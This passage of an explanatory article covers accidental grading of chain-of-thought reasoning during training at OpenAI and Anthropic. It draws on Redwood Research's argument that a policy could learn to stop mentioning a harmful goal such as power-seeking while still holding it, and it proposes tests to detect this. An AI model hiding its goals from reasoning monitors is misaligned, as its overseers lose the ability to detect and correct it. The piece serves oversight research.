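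This is good evidence against a large effect, but both checks could miss a small one. Two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. Redwood argues that if seeing the reasoning changed another 1% of grades, OpenAI's comparison might not reveal it.

Redwood gives an example of a change that would matter but would not move the monitorability score. In this example, the policy mentions a harmful goal, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the affected training runs, and the grader lowers the reward only when it does. Over time the policy might stop mentioning the goal while still having it, and the rest of its reasoning would look the same.

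The affected grader was used in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. In this scenario, the policy mentions the goal in 0.1% of those, or 15 runs in a million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, which would require the policy to mention the goal in 1% of the affected runs. Redwood guesses that the whole training process might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that the pressure could exceed the pressure in almost any published experiment on the subject, but its argument relies on the higher figure and on a guess about scale. OpenAI did not publish the scale, which is commercially sensitive.

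OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The amounts of training OpenAI tested did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties. But a model might learn to omit rare admissions of a harmful goal much faster than it learns to sound confident, and Redwood suggests running similar experiments on properties like this.

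The developer can check this more directly with the matched pairs from reward-model testing. The developer takes ordinary transcripts, adds an admission of a harmful goal to the reasoning, leaves the answer unchanged, and has the original grader score both versions. Waiting for such admissions to occur naturally could take millions of runs, but a few hundred edited pairs would show whether the grader usually penalised them. If the grader did not, this scenario would become much less likely.

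A clean result should reassure the developer only about the kinds of damage the tests were likely to find. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance of large damage and a 5% chance of subtle damage. The tests miss large damage 5% of the time and subtle damage 95% of the time, and they give no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of large damage falls to about 0.6%, but the chance of subtle damage rises slightly to 5.3%. The total falls from 15% to about 6%, and almost all of the remaining risk is subtle damage, which the tests usually miss.

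Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. It puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of harmful goals or similar warning signs at perhaps 3%. These are judgments that depend on how a reader treats missing information. The conclusion looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that undisclosed details favour OpenAI, somewhat weaker to one who ignores claims made without evidence, and not at all convincing to one who assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people.

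OpenAI's staff can look up some of the missing details, and outside assessors may soon be able to as well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal resources, which may include checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

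Withdrawing the affected models might not remove the problem. GPT-5.5 was not subject to the accidental grading, but Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a fault could spread as the creature words did. Rewards for final answers can also change the reasoning before them. Redwood thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

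A fault like this can recur, as it did at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the most recent of several incidents exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos with either of them could not show the effect of the exposure. Another error had already exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding it. A scan of every training run, like the one OpenAI built, can catch the same fault when it has a different cause. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's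 reasoning.

For a model already in use, the decision depends on what the developer uses its reasoning as evidence for. In Redwood's scenario, monitoring the reasoning would probably still catch an attempt to take a harmful action. But reasoning that never mentions harmful goals would be weaker evidence that the model has none. A developer could keep the model in service with its monitors running, but stop citing the lack of such mentions in the safety case for it or for any later model trained on its outputs.
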